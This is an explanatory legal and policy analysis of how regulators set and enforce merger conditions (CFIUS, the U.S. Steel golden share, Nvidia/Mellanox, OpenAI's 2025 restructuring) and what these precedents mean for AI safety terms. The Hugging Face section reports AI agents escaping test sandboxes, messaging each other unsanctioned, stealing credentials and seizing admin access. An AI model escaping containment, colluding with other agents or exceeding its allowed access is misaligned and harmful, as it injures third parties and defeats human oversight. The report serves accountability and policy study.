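A company that signs such an agreement gets "safe harbor", meaning the government will not normally reopen the deal. If the company breaks the agreement, CFIUS can fine it, negotiate a repair plan, ask a court for an injunction, or revoke the safe harbor and start a new review. A new review is the most serious threat because it could end with the president ordering the buyer to sell the acquired company.

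T-Mobile's agreement is confidential, but the committee has described the part the company broke. T-Mobile had to take appropriate measures to prevent unauthorized access to certain sensitive data, and it failed to do so between August 2020 and June 2021. According to Total Telecom, technical problems during the integration with Sprint affected a small number of law enforcement requests for information, and T-Mobile sent data to the wrong agency.

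T-Mobile replied that the data had never left the law enforcement community and that the company had reported the problem in time (Insurance Journal, 2024). CFIUS found that T-Mobile had reported some incidents late, which delayed the investigation, and that the violations had harmed national security. CFIUS did not describe the harm, so outsiders cannot judge which side was exaggerating.

CFIUS has not explained how it first learned of the incidents either. Since it complained that reports were late, it probably heard of most of them from T-Mobile. The public learned of them in August 2024, when the committee disclosed on its website a $60 million penalty it had imposed earlier that year. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that naming the company broke with the committee's usual secrecy.

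A duty to report incidents by a deadline is useful even when the regulator depends on the company for information. The regulator can prove that a report was late by comparing two dates, whereas lawyers can argue for years over whether safeguards were "appropriate". A condition on the acquisition of an AI lab could similarly require the buyer to report any unauthorized access to a model within, say, 72 hours. This works only if reporting late is worse for the company than reporting on time, and it does little about a company that never reports.

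T-Mobile's fine was the largest in CFIUS's history, but about 0.26% of the purchase price. The rules at the time allowed a penalty of up to the value of the deal. CFIUS lists nine penalties since 2018, totaling about $91 million, and T-Mobile's accounts for two thirds of that. For some breaches, including a failure to protect restricted intellectual property, the committee only sent a letter.

### The fourth carrier that Dish was supposed to become

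The merger also reduced the number of national mobile carriers from four to three. The Justice Department chose a structural remedy for this competition problem. Under a consent decree proposed in July 2019, Dish, a satellite television company that owned unused airwave licenses, would become the new fourth carrier.

T-Mobile had to sell Sprint's prepaid business to Dish for $1.4 billion. The business, mainly the Boost Mobile brand, had about nine million customers. T-Mobile also had to offer Dish at least 20,000 cell sites T-Mobile no longer needed, and carry Dish's customers on its network for seven years while Dish built its own. In February 2020 a federal judge relied partly on Dish's plans when he rejected a group of states' attempt to block the merger.

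Dish built a network, and said in June 2023 that it had met its deadline to cover 70% of the population. But it was losing customers, and until the network was ready it depended on T-Mobile, the company it was supposed to compete with. In 2021 T-Mobile planned to switch off an old Sprint network that many Boost phones still used. The Justice Department warned both companies about the effect on Boost customers, and T-Mobile delayed the shutdown by three months.

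By the end of 2024 Boost had only about seven million customers. Dish had become part of EchoStar, a satellite company with heavy debts. In May 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the airwaves, began examining whether EchoStar was using its licenses properly. EchoStar agreed in August to sell some of them to AT&T for about $23 billion, and in September to sell others to SpaceX for about $17 billion. Boost would rely mainly on other carriers' networks, and EchoStar began dismantling much of its own.

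The remedy left three national networks, the outcome it was meant to prevent. T-Mobile had sold what it was required to sell, and nobody could fine it for Dish's failure to win customers. One part of the government had also pressed Dish's owner over the licenses that another part was counting on it to use.

CFIUS's behavioral conditions worked better in one respect than the attempt to turn Dish into a new national carrier, because the committee could still make T-Mobile improve its handling of data years after closing. The comparison is a little unfair, since creating a national carrier is much harder than sending police records to the right recipient. But Dish's experience is a warning for any regulator that hopes to fix an AI merger by creating a new lab. If the new lab has to rent computing power and license models from the merged company, it will be in much the same position as Dish.

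### Security committees and empty seats

Governments worried about a foreign owner often want people inside the company as well as rules for it. Britain did this in January 2024, after e&, a telecoms group controlled by the United Arab Emirates, had built up a 14.6% stake in Vodafone. Ministers issued a final order (a binding set of conditions under the National Security and Investment Act 2021) requiring Vodafone to set up a national security committee to oversee its sensitive work for the UK.

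Breaching a final order can bring up to five years in prison, and the government can fine a business up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher. The fines matter because they don't require a criminal trial. Ministers never used the threat of prison that also backed Murdoch's undertakings at The Times.

One CFIUS case shows how an owner can disable a board's government security committee. The majority shareholders of a company that CFIUS did not name had all its independent directors removed. This left the company without a security director, and the committee stopped functioning. Something similar happened at Ben & Jerry's, where the departed directors could not sue over the social mission. In the CFIUS case, the government could act on its own, and the company paid $8.5 million.

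CFIUS treated the lack of oversight as a breach without having to find that anyone had stolen secrets while the seats were empty, although it was also investigating possible transfers of intellectual property. A safety condition could work the same way. The buyer should be in violation from the first day its safety board has too few members to meet, whether or not the lab releases anything dangerous.

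In another unnamed case, the foreign buyer had promised that certain sensitive assets would go into a protected subsidiary, but not all of them were transferred at closing. The buyer agreed to give up its interest in the subsidiary, and the parties agreed to an $18 million penalty, part of which CFIUS could waive once they had fixed the problem. For an AI lab, the equivalent assets would be model weights and code, which are easy to copy and hard to count, so someone independent should check where they are before the buyer pays.

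### A veto over U.S. Steel

In January 2025, President Biden prohibited Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel. President Trump ordered a new review and in June allowed the purchase on conditions. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* kept the prohibition in force unless the companies signed a national security agreement and remained "in compliance thereafter". A serious breach could therefore put Nippon Steel's ownership in question, a much bigger threat than a fine.

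The agreement also gave the government a golden share. According to S&P Global, the president or someone he chooses must consent before U.S. Steel can:

- reduce the investments promised in the agreement
- move production or jobs out of the US
- buy competing businesses in the US
- change its name, move its headquarters or reincorporate abroad
- make certain decisions about closing or idling plants, trade, labor and foreign sourcing

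The government can also appoint a director. The companies did not publish the security agreement (Herald-Star, 2025), but they wrote the golden share's powers into U.S. Steel's corporate charter. Delaware law normally lets the holders of a class of shares vote on any charter amendment that would weaken that class's rights, and the government holds the only share of this class. Nippon Steel therefore should not be able to remove the veto alone, unlike Magnum, which could rewrite the rules for Ben & Jerry's board.

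Oddly, the charter gives control of the veto to Trump by name while he is president, but to the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other president, according to PublicSource. In November 2025, Trump delegated his powers to one Commerce Department official and appointed another as the director (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President*).

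### The telephone call about Granite City

The first known test came less than three months after the purchase. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told about 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel there in November but would keep paying them. The plant had stopped making its own steel in 2023 and was rolling slabs from elsewhere.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, heard about the plan and called U.S. Steel's chief executive, Dave Burritt. Lutnick said he would not allow it and that Trump would use the golden share, according to Fortune (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal. Within days the company announced it would keep supplying the plant.

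The White House confirmed that it had blocked U.S. Steel's decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". The company would not discuss this and said only that it had found a solution, according to Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025). There is little reason to doubt the White House's version, given how quickly the company changed its mind.

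The government never formally used the veto, so nobody had to decide whether it applied. U.S. Steel could argue that a plant with a full payroll did not count as idle, and it insisted that it was complying with the agreement. The steelworkers' union accused it of trying to "wiggle out". The company apparently preferred to run the plant rather than test its argument against a president who could threaten its owner's whole investment.

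Lutnick found out about the plan to shut down the steel plant because U.S. Steel had told the workforce, and such a plan is impossible to hide from 800 people. But a decision to release an AI model may involve a few dozen employees and take effect in minutes, so a veto over releases would need a rule that no release is valid without written consent, and enough access to the lab to notice when one is being prepared.

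### Stopping a decision and punishing it

With a fine, the company acts first, and the regulator then has to discover the breach, prove it and choose a penalty. In T-Mobile's case, this took about three years from the last incident. The company keeps whatever it gained in the meantime. A veto requires the company to persuade the government before it acts, so any delay holds up the company. This suits irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights.

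Using a veto also takes less evidence. Enforcing Live Nation's decree required proof that the company had withheld concerts to punish a venue, but Lutnick did not have to prove U.S. Steel's motives or show that closing the plant would cause harm.

That makes a veto easy to abuse. Granite City makes sheet steel for construction, containers, pipes and cars, so the plant is tied much more clearly to votes than to national security. The local congresswoman, Nikki Budzinski, celebrated the reversal in a post that Transport Topics reproduced. The decision may still have been good for the town, and in December 2025 U.S. Steel said it would restart a blast furnace there to meet demand. But a president could use the same power to reward a supporter, or withhold consent until the company did him an unrelated favor.

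The workers the golden share is supposed to protect cannot rely on it either. During the union's 2026 contract talks, the labor law professor Alvin Velazquez said it could strengthen workers' bargaining position under a consistently pro-union president, but was otherwise "a wild card" (Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026)). The golden share does not stop U.S. Steel from moving work to non-union plants within the US, which was one of the union's main fears. Granite City is protected until 2027 and the other plants until 2035.

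A veto over an AI lab would be more tempting to misuse than one over a steel plant. A government could delay a chatbot because it disliked the chatbot's answers about the president, or allow a dangerous model because the military wanted it. The drafter can reduce the first risk by limiting the veto to stated safety grounds, requiring written reasons by a fixed deadline and letting a court review them. The second is harder to prevent because the holder of a golden share can block a decision but doesn't have to. A government veto should therefore be used only in addition to an outside testing requirement.

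### What Nvidia promised China

Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI models. In 2019 it agreed to pay $6.9 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment lets thousands of those chips work together. Both companies had large sales in China, so they needed approval from China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR).

After almost a year of review, SAMR approved the deal in April 2020 with seven conditions. Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020) explains the public ones. Nvidia could not force customers to buy its chips and Mellanox's equipment together. It had to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, keep its products compatible with competitors' equipment, and protect those competitors' confidential information. SAMR had some reason to worry, since it estimated Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for these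 chips at 95% or more.

Nvidia also had to let customers stockpile up to a year's supply, a term SAMR had never imposed before. Akin Gump, a law firm, thought it was partly a precaution in case the US government tightened its export rules, so lawyers anticipated the conflict more than two years before it happened.

In October 2022 the US barred Nvidia from selling its most powerful AI chips to China without a license. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and a year later the US restricted those too. A year's stockpile could ease shortages in the first few months of a ban, but not supply Chinese customers with chips that did not exist in 2020.

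### A promise that the law would not let Nvidia keep

SAMR opened an investigation in December 2024. On September 15, 2025, it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated both China's anti-monopoly law and the 2020 decision, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025). In later regulatory filings, Nvidia linked the findings to US export controls, which allowed it to offer Chinese customers only weaker chips, according to *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US for China's Mellanox*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post. Nvidia has an obvious interest in blaming the US government, but its explanation fits the conditions well.

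If that is the whole case, Nvidia had no lawful option. Selling its best chips to China would have broken American law, and withholding them arguably broke its promise to supply Chinese customers without discrimination. Nvidia could argue that it treated all its Chinese customers alike, and that "non-discriminatory" never meant selling them the same chips as American customers. SAMR evidently did not accept this, at least at the preliminary stage.

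AI safety commitments could have the same problem. A buyer might promise to give a foreign safety institute access to every new model, but its own government might then restrict the export of model weights. Or the buyer might promise to refuse military work, and the government might later order it to supply the armed forces.

The promise could include an exception for anything the law forbids, but a broad exception is dangerous because large companies help to shape the law. A buyer that regretted its ban on military work could lobby for a government order that released it from the ban. A better clause would suspend only the part of the promise that has become illegal, and only while it remains illegal. It would also require the buyer to notify the regulator at once and offer the closest lawful substitute. For example, if the foreign institute could no longer receive the weights, its staff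 might test the model on the lab's own computers.

### A finding timed for the trade talks

SAMR published its finding while American and Chinese officials were in Madrid for trade negotiations, as Bloomberg's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) noted. Engadget's *China says NVIDIA's Mellanox acquisition violated antitrust law* relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that the regulator had reached its conclusion weeks earlier and held it back. Even without that report, the timing is hard to attribute to chance.

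The finding could be a bargaining move and still be correct. A condition that a company cannot meet is unusually useful for bargaining, because the regulator always has a real breach available and can choose when to announce it and when to stop pursuing it. Caixin Global (2025) puts the maximum fine at 10% of the previous year's revenue. If SAMR counted worldwide revenue, the maximum would have been about $13 billion when it announced the finding, nearly twice the price of Mellanox.

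As of early December 2026, almost two years after opening the investigation, SAMR had announced neither a final decision nor a fine. The conditions are still in force. Since April 2026 Nvidia has been able to apply to have them lifted, but they do not expire until SAMR agrees. There is a good case for designing safety commitments this way, because the danger may well last longer than the negotiators expected. But it leaves the company dependent on the regulator, and SAMR has little reason to give up a useful source of pressure without getting something in return.

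The two remaining conditions are secret. Akin Gump noted in 2020 that SAMR had never before redacted part of a merger decision, and guessed that the reason was national security. On December 2, 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said Nvidia's top lawyer had disclosed that the company promised not to move certain critical technology to the United States. Moolenaar did not identify the technology or say whether the promise still applied, and Reuters could not establish whether it was one of the two redacted conditions. *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (Associated Press, 2026) also reported the lawyer's testimony.

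Anyone who read SAMR's decision in 2020 could see that something was missing, but the contents of Nvidia's agreement with China were hidden from the US until the week of CBS News' report, *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing*. In the meantime, American officials spent years writing export rules for Nvidia's products, apparently without knowing what the company had promised China about where its technology could go.

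Some secrecy is reasonable in security agreements, because the details may help an enemy choose what to attack. But Britain normally publishes a notice summarizing each final order, leaving out only what is sensitive for commercial or national security reasons. A similar notice for AI safety conditions would let other governments see whether a law they were drafting would make a promise impossible to keep.

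## OpenAI's restructuring: safety terms set by two attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on safety terms before they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. The deal changed who owned a leading AI lab and how its nonprofit parent controlled it. It was not an acquisition, because no outside company bought the lab and the nonprofit that started it still chooses the directors, but it is probably the closest precedent for a government setting safety terms when a lab is sold. The main document is public, unlike the DeepMind agreement.

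Before the restructuring, the nonprofit controlled a for-profit company that capped its investors' returns. The deal removed the cap and turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest.

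### Why charity law reached AI safety

The people a charity is meant to help usually cannot sue it, so state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so both states had a role in supervising it. California law also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there, as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI states.

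In December 2024 the California attorney general's office asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit. The Markup (2025) reports that the office's letter cited OpenAI's articles of incorporation, under which its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose". A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation argued that OpenAI had already failed to protect those assets.

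The attorneys general's power concerns charitable property, not dangerous technology. It extended to safety because OpenAI's charitable mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so carelessness about safety could count as neglecting that mission. An attorney general would have a much weaker case for safety terms if a charity owned an AI lab only to pay for scholarships.

OpenAI first proposed a structure that would have sidelined the nonprofit. The attorneys general rejected it, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the plan. OpenAI (2025) defended its restructuring in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, saying its structure had changed over the years so that it could pursue its mission in the face of "intense competition from for-profit companies".

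Bonta's office signed the memorandum with the nonprofit on October 27, 2025, and he told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, issued a "statement of no objection". The two states' terms are nearly the same, according to a comparison by Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the restructuring.

On OpenAI's side, only the nonprofit signed the memorandum, not the new company that builds the models. If the company breaks a promise in the memorandum, California's clearest claim is against the nonprofit for failing to make the company comply.

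### What OpenAI agreed to

The nonprofit holds the company's Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint directors and also let it remove them. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or weaken the rights of the Class N shares.

The nonprofit's board can give up these shares. It must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, which gives him time to go to court but no veto. The notice term is well drafted because the 21 days do not start until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and the nonprofit must pay for any outside experts the attorney general needs to review them.

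On safety and security questions, the company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not the "pecuniary interests of stockholders". This is much stricter than the balancing that public benefit corporations usually require of their directors. But it does not require caution, because a director could sincerely believe that humanity would be better off if OpenAI released a powerful model before a less careful competitor did. The rule also depends on motive, as the Live Nation decree did, so a breach would be hard to prove.

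The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require the company to reduce risks, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A separate contract was to give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to send this contract to the attorney general but has not published it, so outsiders do not know which actions it covers.

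Under the memorandum, the committee "will continue to have" its power to halt releases. The memorandum also requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't specify how much notice or require his consent. Abolishing the power would presumably be a breach, but narrowing it after giving notice might not be.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information it does. Within a year, at least one more nonprofit director had to be off the company's board. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, though the board decides who qualifies.

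The company must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. OpenAI has to supply "timely information about its operations" before these meetings. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar duty to give Jennings advance notice of significant changes in governance.

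| Term | Who can act on a breach | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit appoints the company's directors | The nonprofit; California | Removal of directors or a court order |
| Only the mission counts on safety questions | The nonprofit; perhaps a large stockholder; California, less clearly | Removal of directors or a court order |
| Committee can halt a release | The nonprofit, under its contract with the company; California, if the committee loses its power | A court order, if it comes in time |
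| Two directors serve only on the nonprofit's board | California | An order to appoint another |
| Notice, meetings and reports | California | An order to provide them |

The memorandum assigns disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco but specifies no penalty for a breach. California would therefore probably seek a court order requiring OpenAI to comply, which is also the only remedy under the Mission Health contract. Delaware's attorney general could try to enforce her state's version of these terms, at least through her general powers over Delaware charities.

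The memorandum has no end date, unlike the Fitbit commitments, and neither side can terminate it alone. The attorney general kept all his other powers, so he can still use charity law against directors who misuse charitable assets. He promised not to object to the restructuring on the condition that what OpenAI had told him was accurate. If OpenAI misled him, he could object now, but investors have already received their shares and a court might be reluctant to take them back.

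Members of the public have no stated right to enforce these terms, but a dissenting director might be able to sue to enforce them. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians* (1964), California's Supreme Court let a minority of a charity's trustees sue to protect its assets. OpenAI could reply that Delaware law governs its directors, and a director who wanted to sue would first have to oppose nearly all the others.

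### The critics and the overlapping boards

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the for-profit. This slightly overstates the case, since the nonprofit's board did fire Sam Altman in 2023. But his quick return made later directors less likely to try anything similar, and he now sits on the boards of both the nonprofit and the for-profit.

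California Attorney General Bonta defended the deal in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), saying the concessions he secured ensured that "safety will be prioritized". Both officials promised to keep watching OpenAI. Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", in remarks that Not For Private Gain quoted in November 2025. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked how it would protect the nonprofit's independence.

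The critics' best argument is that most of the directors who are supposed to restrain the company on the nonprofit's behalf also sit on the company's board. The memorandum requires them to take annual training in their separate duties, and the company's chief compliance officer is one of the teachers.

On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding another separate director, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, only to the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the deal, says this "just barely" met the requirement. That is unfair on timing, but only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now have no duties to the company, and the other nine can outvote them. Anyone can at least check this term by counting the directors.

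The independence rule is harder to check. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups, called this "evidence of self-dealing" in a letter to Bonta, according to a Sacramento Bee story on ArcaMax. The group asked him to revisit the whole deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

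A director who owns shares in a supplier has not necessarily put his own interests first, and a board can properly approve contracts with that supplier. But Not For Private Gain notes that two directors appointed in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The company's board can still declare them independent, because the memorandum lets it decide whether a relationship could compromise a director's judgment. A fixed limit on business ties would have left less room to dispute whether a director is independent.

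### Two delays and a shelved model

The best evidence that the committee has real influence is Kolter's 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had also delayed other models by asking for more data before its final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

Two formal delays are more than DeepMind's ethics board is known to have achieved. They also weaken Weissman's claim that the nonprofit never imposes its values. However, Kolter was describing his own committee, and there is no public account of which models it delayed, why or for how long. A few days' delay to finish paperwork would be much weaker evidence than a three-month delay that let a competitor release first. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee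 has not yet asked for a major sacrifice.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the model had fallen short in internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it did not meet company standards for alignment, which means doing what its developers intend. OpenAI sacrificed a planned release for safety, but the committee is not known to have made the decision. OpenAI's managers can hold back a model without an order from the nonprofit, and they would presumably have done so here even without the memorandum.

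The committee also needs a standard to judge models against. OpenAI's main standard is its Preparedness Framework, a company document from April 2025 that sets out when a model is too dangerous to release. In it, OpenAI promised further rules before any model reached "critical" capability, the highest risk level. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI rated an earlier Astra model "critical" for hacking without having added those rules. OpenAI paused some of the model's training and promised in August 2026 to update the framework, then resumed its largest training run on August 28.

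In May 2026, OpenAI published a second, narrower document to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and with European rules. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking this one. The older framework says that OpenAI will work with outsiders to test its models, while the new one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The new document also mainly covers released models, whereas the older one covers models used inside the company. If a company can choose which of its promises carry penalties, it will probably choose the easier ones.

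A committee of part-time directors would need staff to investigate the company's test results. The memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but the nonprofit's board has to ask for them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the board decides. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to dismiss the committee, but he did not describe an organization that expects to check the company's work.

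### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models when its AI agents got out of their isolated test environments and onto the internet. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. They stole credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

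OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the attack. According to Not For Private Gain's chronology, agents that were supposed to be separate had been exchanging messages since May 12. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble were not running on these tests. OpenAI realized its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

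The power to halt a release could not have prevented the harm, which happened during testing of models OpenAI had not released. The committee's wider authority covers "model development", so it could arguably have ordered the tests to stop. Whether OpenAI would have had to obey depends on the unpublished contract.

The committee would also have needed to know what was happening. Kolter is entitled to the safety information that goes to the company's board, but neither he nor the board will receive a warning sign if staff do not understand it or do not report it. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, which is useful but comes after the damage.

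The break-in may have breached the 2025 terms. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission, and the evidence seems to support no stronger conclusion. The duty applies to directors and members of the committee, but the known decisions in June and July came from technical staff. Even a reckless decision to continue a test does not prove that anyone was considering stockholders' interests. California would have a better case if it found that the directors had known about the escapes and kept the tests going to meet a launch date.

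One term does concern the company's conduct directly. OpenAI promised to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" as it develops AI. But the term doesn't specify which measures or how well they must work, so OpenAI could probably satisfy it with safeguards that failed. HCA makes much the same argument about its promise to keep providing cancer care.

The duty to inform the attorney general has a similar gap. It provides for regular meetings but sets no deadline for reporting an incident, and it gives his office no right to inspect OpenAI's systems or copy its records on demand. The monitoring trustee in the Fitbit case has far better access to Google. So Bonta used a subpoena to seek details of the break-in. His office served it on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

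### What California sued over

Bonta sued the nonprofit and the company on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under two general laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither claim depends on the 2025 terms, so the lawsuit is not evidence that California is enforcing them. Bonta might still cite the terms as evidence of what OpenAI promised, but he can win without proving that OpenAI broke any of them.

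Bonta filed in San Francisco, the venue set in the memorandum for disputes, but that does not connect the case to the memorandum either. OpenAI is based there, so he would probably have gone to the same court anyway.

The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public by describing its test environments as secure and closely monitored. This allegation treats OpenAI's safety statements much as the FTC proposed to treat WhatsApp's privacy statements.

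Bonta also says OpenAI obstructed his investigation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, a year of scheduled meetings did not give California a clear understanding of OpenAI's testing.

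OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other labs' models have also broken into outside systems during tests. That may make the problem look less like one company's carelessness, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

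These general laws carry penalties that the memorandum lacks. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be only $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted every deceptive communication separately, which could produce a far larger sum. Bonta also wants the defendants to give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also seeking orders that would make OpenAI change how it tests models, which probably matter most for a company of its size.

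Suing the nonprofit is awkward because any penalty it pays will come out of the charitable assets that Bonta's office is supposed to protect. A safety condition that fines a charity for its subsidiary's conduct would have the same problem, so the penalty should fall on the company that profits from the breach.

Private groups have also turned to general law. In November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX over unauthorized attacks by the companies' models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Whitmer among the lawyers. The groups could use only general law against all five companies, because four of them never signed anything like OpenAI's memorandum. To have standing under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs, unlike an attorney general,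 have had to show since 2004 that they lost money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time to fight the practice it complains about.

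## Which authorities could set safety conditions, and the deals that escape review

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI because a charity controlled it. A government that wants safety terms in the sale of an ordinary for-profit lab needs another source of authority. Competition authorities review far more takeovers than anyone else, but they can act only against harm to competition. National security officials can demand broader terms, though in the US only when the buyer is foreign. License-and-hire deals may leave regulators with no merger to review.

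| Authority | When it can act | What its conditions must address |
|---|---|---|
| Competition authority | The deal counts as a merger under its rules | A loss of competition |
| CFIUS | A foreign buyer acquires control of a US business, or certain smaller stakes | A risk to US national security |
| UK government, under the National Security and Investment Act | A buyer of any nationality gains control of a company or asset with a UK connection | A risk to UK national security |
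| UK ministers, on public-interest grounds | A merger qualifies for review and affects a listed public interest | That public interest |
| US communications regulator | The deal transfers a license it issued | The public interest, broadly defined |
| State attorney general | A charity gives up assets or control | The charity's purpose |

### Why a competition remedy has to fix a competition problem

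In the US, the Clayton Act bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. A buyer can refuse an agency's terms and go to court, where the agency has to prove that the deal violates the Act. According to Freshfields' *AI Dealmaking in an Era of Industrial Policy* (2026), agencies are more open to behavioral commitments that "directly and cleanly resolve the identified competitive harm". When Microsoft bought the game publisher Activision, for example, the European Commission worried that Microsoft would keep Activision's games off rival streaming services. Microsoft agreed to license the games free of charge for ten years.

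A promise to test whether models can help make biological weapons would not solve a problem like that. A buyer might volunteer such a promise to get quick approval, but an agency could not block the deal merely because the buyer refused to make one.

### Do labs compete on safety?

An agency could try to get around this limit by treating safety as an aspect of quality on which labs compete. Regulators already accept that a merger can harm customers without raising prices. In the CMA's *Appendix F*, a British regulatory taskforce listed lower service quality among the harms that acquisitions by powerful technology companies can cause.

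In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The justices reasoned that competition improves every element of a bargain, including "quality, service, safety, and durability". That reasoning helps an agency that wants to protect competition on safety.

The agency would still need evidence that the labs compete on safety. When the CMA reviewed Microsoft's deal with the chatbot startup Inflection, it considered whether the chatbot's emotional intelligence made it a serious competitor. Rivals did not think so, and they could have copied its features if customers came to value them. To show competition on safety, an agency would need to prove that customers had switched to the more careful lab or that rivals had improved their testing to keep up.

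It might find such evidence among business customers, who have good reason to pay for a model that does not leak their data or delete their files. But if a model helps someone make a pathogen, most victims will not be the lab's customers. The argument therefore works best for risks that customers would pay to avoid, which are not the ones that most worry people who want safety terms.

The argument that competition makes AI safer can also work against the agency. If labs skip tests because they are racing each other, a merger might make them more careful. The 1978 ruling would make it hard for the merging labs to use this as a defense, but the agency would still be asking a judge to accept its argument when many AI researchers think the opposite.

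No competition authority is known to have imposed an AI safety condition on this theory. The FTC's current leadership seems unlikely to try. In September 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

### National security powers reach further in Britain

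CFIUS can demand mitigation agreements only when the buyer is foreign, and the US government's golden share in U.S. Steel also depended on a foreign buyer. Britain's National Security and Investment Act does not require a foreign buyer, so ministers can review one British company's purchase of another. They can also set conditions on buyers from friendly countries. In September 2025, according to Slaughter and May, they attached conditions to the American company IonQ's $1.08 billion purchase of Oxford Ionics, a British quantum computing company.

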